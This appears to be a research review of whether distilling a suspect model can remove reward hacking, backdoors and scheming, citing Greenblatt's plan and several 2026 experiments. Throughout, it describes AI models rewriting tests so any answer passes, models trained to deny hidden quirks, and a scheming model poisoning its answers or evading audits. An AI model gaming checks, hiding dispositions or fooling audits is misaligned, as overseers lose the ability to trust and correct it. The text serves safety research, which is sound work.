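Removing hacks from the original training is harder than leaving them out of distillation. A model can learn useful skills from an attempt that also contains a hack, so discarding all such attempts might stop it from becoming capable. Reinforcement learning also rewards any hack that the filter misses, so the filter has to be very reliable. Once the capable model exists, the developer can choose distillation tasks that show its abilities but not its faults.

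The plan works only if copying takes few resources, the developer can clean the data, and the student doesn't pick up the disposition from the cleaned data or regain it in further training.

### The cost of copying

The Qwen3 results described earlier are good evidence that copying abilities learned through reinforcement learning takes little compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, treats distillation as a key step in teaching models to reason, but doubts that very small samples of another company's outputs have much effect.

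Copying what a model learned in pretraining takes more compute. Greenblatt doesn't know whether anyone could distil a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute. He also wants a student about as capable as its teacher, whereas most distillation produces a smaller and weaker one. To test whether this is possible, a developer could distil a reasoning model into its own base model at several compute budgets and measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the student recovers, especially on tasks outside the distillation data. Starting the student from the teacher's base model may avoid some of the ability lost when copying an unrelated model, but it also makes subliminal learning possible.

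### Hacks that a filter misses

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm a few bad examples can do. In their task, a model has to combine some numbers to reach a target and write the answer into a program. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. OpenAI's o4-mini made 16,000 attempts and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, which is a common way to filter distillation data, but about 1.2% of those were hacks.

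They fine-tuned students on this data, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. The students almost never hacked at first, so a check straight after distillation would have found little. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion) hacked more than 96% of the time, though neither learned to hack without the distillation. Llama 3.1 (8 billion) stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

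The filter was poor because hacks pass the test. Checking the arithmetic would have caught every hack, but few real tasks can be checked so exactly. *Steering RL Training* examined what happens when detectors make mistakes. With a perfect detector, penalising hacks or leaving them out of reinforcement learning prevented hacking without reducing performance. Less accurate detectors also reduced hacking, but made the model somewhat worse at coding. A developer with a near-perfect detector may therefore not need distillation. Greenblatt's plan is most useful when a detector is good enough to clean a fixed dataset but not to withstand reinforcement learning.

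Removing only some of the bad data can have unexpected effects, because bad examples sometimes have a stronger effect when mixed with good ones (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, *Homeopathic Learning*). In one experiment, students trained only on number lists from a German-speaking teacher never answered in German. When 30% of the lists came from that teacher and the rest from the unmodified model, students answered in German 58.7% of the time, but only if the prompt contained a name that had marked the German-speaking teacher's lists. The contrast apparently lets the student link the behaviour to the name instead of to the task. A developer who tests suspicious data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The effect requires a feature that distinguishes the bad prompts, which scattered hacks may lack.

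Researchers could measure how good a filter has to be by planting a known number of subtle hacks in clean data, filtering it, then testing student models trained on the filtered data, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Clean data that carries the disposition

Even perfect filtering of the training data may not keep misbehaviour out of the trained model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for that one. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, inspected them by hand, and trained the same model on them with the instruction removed from the prompts. The model hacked more than it had before training. When they left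 the instruction in the training prompts, it hacked less.

This resembles Greenblatt's plan, but uses an instruction instead of a disposition acquired in training. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. In half of these passages the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them, even though the final programs were honest. The same data also made GPT-4o hack more, so the effect does not depend entirely on the student and teacher being the same model. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training, though still more than when the instruction stayed in.

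The dataset had only 146 examples, all of one kind of task. The researchers did not test whether deleting the reasoning would remove the effect. If it would, the developer has a simple remedy, but distillation from reasoning models relies largely on that reasoning.

Subliminal learning and Imprinting show that traits can also pass through data without such visible traces. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) extends this to models that take actions. Its student models inherited a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from safe tasks that did not require it. Neither a keyword filter nor a language model that audited the data prevented this. Auditing one example at a time can miss a pattern across the dataset, including one that the filter creates.

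Greenblatt anticipated this problem. The outputs may contain so much information about the teacher that training gives the student a similar internal structure, even if no single output is bad. A clean base model may already have some parts of that structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces misalignment after narrow fine-tuning to a pre-existing activation pattern. When the researchers removed this pattern during fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Prevention worked better than repair, which supports starting from a clean model, even though that model may already contain the pattern.

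Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change in the weights and $S$ for the covariance matrix of the changes, they estimate the direction of the trait as

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

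The method assumes that the datasets all pass on the trait to a similar degree but train different abilities. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 along an ability direction, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction. The averages are 6 and 1, so the average change points mostly toward the ability. The variances are 10.67 and 0.02, and the movements along the two directions are uncorrelated, so multiplying the average change by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. This gives 0.56 and 50, which points almost entirely toward the trait.

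In tests on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the method found inherited animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. But it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to strengthen that direction in the model and see what changes. It could also miss a trait that passes on unevenly. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is a smaller threat because the student does not inherit it reliably. Their argument is less convincing for reward hacking, which could do harm in programming even if it appeared nowhere else.

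A direct test would start with two equally capable teachers from the same base model, only one of which had learned to hack. Researchers would filter both teachers' outputs equally strictly and distil each set into copies of the base model, once with the written reasoning and once without. If the students of the hacking teacher hacked more, the filtered data must have carried the disposition to hack.

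### Further reinforcement learning

Greenblatt's other hope, which he calls more speculative, is that a student trained by imitation only predicts what a schemer would write, without having stable aims of its own. If so, training it to imitate people, or a weaker model that does not scheme, might remove the schemer's behaviour, and a little reinforcement learning might then restore its abilities. He suggests labelling the schemer's outputs "Potentially misaligned AI:" and the others "Fully aligned AI:", then doing reinforcement learning only under the second label.

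Reinforcement learning is dangerous here because it favours whatever scores best, and the student can already imitate a capable schemer. Suppose the model is a mixture of policies, as described earlier, and the schemer's policy starts with a weight of 1%. If each round of training multiplies its weight relative to a weaker, honest policy by 1.5, its share is about 7% after five rounds and 57% after twelve. A small amount of training could therefore be safe even if slightly more is not.

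The students in *Countdown-Code* behaved much like this, although their training rewarded hacking, which a careful developer would try to avoid. Later training that does not reward the misbehaviour looks less dangerous. He et al. fine-tuned a model on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time, then reduced this to 3.8% with ordinary safety examples. Further fine-tuning on reasoning data barely changed the rate, while 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. When they used PEARL for the repair instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the rate stayed below 2% even after the additional insecure code. This evidence is indirect because the models kept their old weights and the later training was not reinforcement learning.

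Training on the original model's own answers may restore lost ability more reliably than reinforcement learning. In 2026 researchers made 15 versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different backdoor, and trained them on pirate-style answers from a small Llama model. They then briefly trained each version on answers it had given to ordinary prompts before the pirate training. This often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the backdoor, and about 320 answers worked best. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, reinforcement learning did not consistently restore the abilities that models had lost by copying another model.

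The result contrasts with the sleeper-agent replication, where training a pirate-speaking model to talk normally brought its backdoor back. The new training was short, which may explain the difference. The researchers also used the backdoor rate to pick the best point in each run, which a real developer could not do.

More importantly, they assumed that the backdoored model's answers were not poisoned. A scheming model might write answers designed to restore its disposition in the model trained on them, or pass it on subliminally without trying to. The researchers suggest training on a small number of answers many times, to leave less room for poison. To test this, one team could control the original model's answers and try to restore the backdoor while another tries to prevent it. To test Greenblatt's plan, researchers could give the students of a misaligned teacher and those of an aligned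 one equal amounts of reinforcement learning, and see whether the first group starts to misbehave sooner.

### The double bind

In June 2026 researchers at Redwood Research described a "distillation double bind", in which they argued that distilling a suspect model is useful whether or not its misalignment transfers to the student. If the misalignment transfers, a weaker student should be worse at hiding it, so auditing the student can provide evidence about the teacher. If it doesn't, the developer gets a more capable model it can trust.

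| | Student cannot hide misalignment | Student could hide misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment transfers | Audit finds it | Audit finds nothing, student is dangerous |
| Misalignment does not transfer | Audit finds nothing, student is safe | Audit finds nothing, student is safe and more capable |

One of these outcomes is dangerous, and the developer cannot tell it apart from the two safe ones. Suppose misalignment transfers half the time and audits catch 80% of misaligned students. Of 100 students, 50 are safe, 40 fail the audit and 10 are misaligned but pass. A student that passes then has a one in six chance of being misaligned. Audits will probably catch fewer misaligned students as capabilities increase, and Greenblatt wants a student with nearly all of the teacher's abilities.

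Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested the two halves of the argument separately. To test the first, they used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). Each had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained to deny it. They distilled each version into the original Llama, using that version's answers to everyday prompts. The table shows how often (in percent) the models admitted their quirks under three system prompts.

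| System prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4 | 16 |
| Honesty | 7 | 40 |
| Direct question | 22 | 65 |

The student figures are the highest from each training run, but the researchers report that the result does not depend on this choice. Distillation from a teacher without a quirk rarely produced false confessions. Under the direct-question prompt, the rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the quirks and 16.5% for the other two. The extra admissions also helped an auditor that did not know the quirk. From three answers, it identified at least the topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers.

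For a few quirks, the students admitted the quirk more at first and less as distillation continued, perhaps because they learned it before they learned to hide it. Greenblatt had suggested questioning a student partway through distillation for a similar reason. He also warned that sceptics might not accept such evidence unless it led to visibly bad outputs that people could check.

The incriminating half has other weaknesses. The gains largely disappeared in a small Llama student with a different base model, so a developer would need an earlier version of the suspect model itself, and confidence that this version was not already scheming. The gains were also small when the teachers seemed to have lost awareness of their own quirks, since a student cannot reveal a disposition that neither model can describe. Deleting every answer that visibly showed a quirk did not significantly change how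 often students admitted to it. That helps with incrimination but is a problem for Greenblatt's plan, which relies on filtering to keep the disposition out.

Prasanna and colleagues distilled mathematical ability from teacher models that had a hidden preference for a particular animal. Training for more passes on fewer examples kept the gain in mathematics while substantially reducing the inherited preference. So did inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so that the model links the trait to the instruction.

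A favourite animal is a weak stand-in for misalignment. The researchers chose it because the misaligned teachers they had trained were too poor at mathematics to pass on much ability. Inoculation prompting also requires the developer to know the trait, and it can leave a model that shows the trait only under certain prompts. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on reward-hacking examples with an inoculation instruction. When they mixed in ordinary examples, misaligned answers under the instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary prompt did not change, so an audit that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

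Prasanna and colleagues note that they did not test the double bind itself. Testing it would require a teacher that recognises audits and behaves well during them, and no existing model organism does so reliably. With such a teacher, researchers could distil it into students of increasing ability and count how many were misaligned but still passed a blind audit.
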